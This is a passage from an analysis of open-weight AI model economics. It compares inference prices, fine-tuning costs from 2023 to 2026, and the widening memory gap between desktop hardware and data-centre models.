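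*The Price of Progress* also finds that much of the recent progress on hard benchmarks came from models that cost more to run. Open models show this pattern. In late 2025 DeepSeek charged $0.42 per million output tokens for V3.2. According to The Decoder, V4-Flash launched at $0.28 and V4-Pro at $3.48. Three months later Moonshot AI charged $15 for Kimi K3, as *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports. Within a year, the price of V3.2's level of ability fell by a third, while the price of the best open model rose to about 36 times V3.2's.

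The rise may not last. DeepSeek later cut V4-Pro's price by 75%, and Amazon charges $3 per million output tokens for Ergo, according to eTeknix.

### Fine-tuning in 2023 and 2026

Fine-tuning has split in the same way. At $1 an hour, the 24-hour QLoRA job on LLaMA 65B would cost $24. If its 9,000 examples averaged 500 tokens and each was used three times, the job processed 13.5 million training tokens. The table shows what the same amount of training costs in late 2026.

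| Job | Smallest practical hardware | Price |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B, 2023 | One 48 GB GPU | $24 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 2026 | Eight B300s, 2,304 GB | $430 on Tinker |
| Qwen3.8-27B, 2026 | One 24 GB gaming card | $14–55 on Together AI or Tinker |

Fine-tuning the best open-weight model costs about 18 times as much as it did in 2023. It needs 48 times the memory, which almost exactly matches the growth in model size. The method has hardly changed, since both the 2023 job and the current one train LoRA adapters on 4-bit weights. The current job costs $430 through a tuning service, which is still a small sum for a company.

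Fine-tuning a 27-billion-parameter model with QLoRA takes roughly 20 GB of GPU memory and would run for about ten hours on an RTX 3090, a card released in 2020. The result should be far better than anything based on LLaMA 65B because the base model, which did not exist in 2023, is far better.

The comparison leaves out reinforcement learning, which now produces much of the improvement in developers' leading models. To improve Kimi K3.1 Pro beyond what Moonshot AI has done, an outsider would need to train on many more tokens than in the small reinforcement learning job priced earlier, which would already cost $45,600.

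### Where the gap to data centres has widened

The gap between the memory that the best open models need and what a desktop machine can hold has widened. This is the most certain trend because anyone can check the size of a released file. In 2025 one desktop machine could hold the leading open model at 4 bits. By the end of 2026, the best open models needed several such machines or a server. The memory shortage has made this worse, but one year of high prices is weak evidence about prices in 2028.

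The matched comparisons leave little doubt that one person can do far more with desktop hardware than in 2023. It is less clear whether the gap between desktop and frontier models has narrowed. Epoch AI's scores suggest that models running on a gaming card lagged GPT-4 by ten months and o1 by seven, while the rough check for 2026 gives a lag of thirteen months. Three pairs of models on two tests are too few to show a trend, but all three are consistent with a lag of about a year, and a little longer in real use.

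Models that fit on one gaming card are surprisingly close in capability to those that need a server. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open models of any size lagged by three months on average, so a user limited to one card was perhaps three to nine months further behind. The gap would probably be larger on long, difficult work, as it is for V4.1-Flash on long coding tasks.

Smaller models also help server owners, who can run several times as many agents on V4.1-Flash as on V4-Pro with the same chips. A better small model can let someone with one card hold a conversation that used to need a server, but it brings them no closer to matching a data centre at running thousands of agents.
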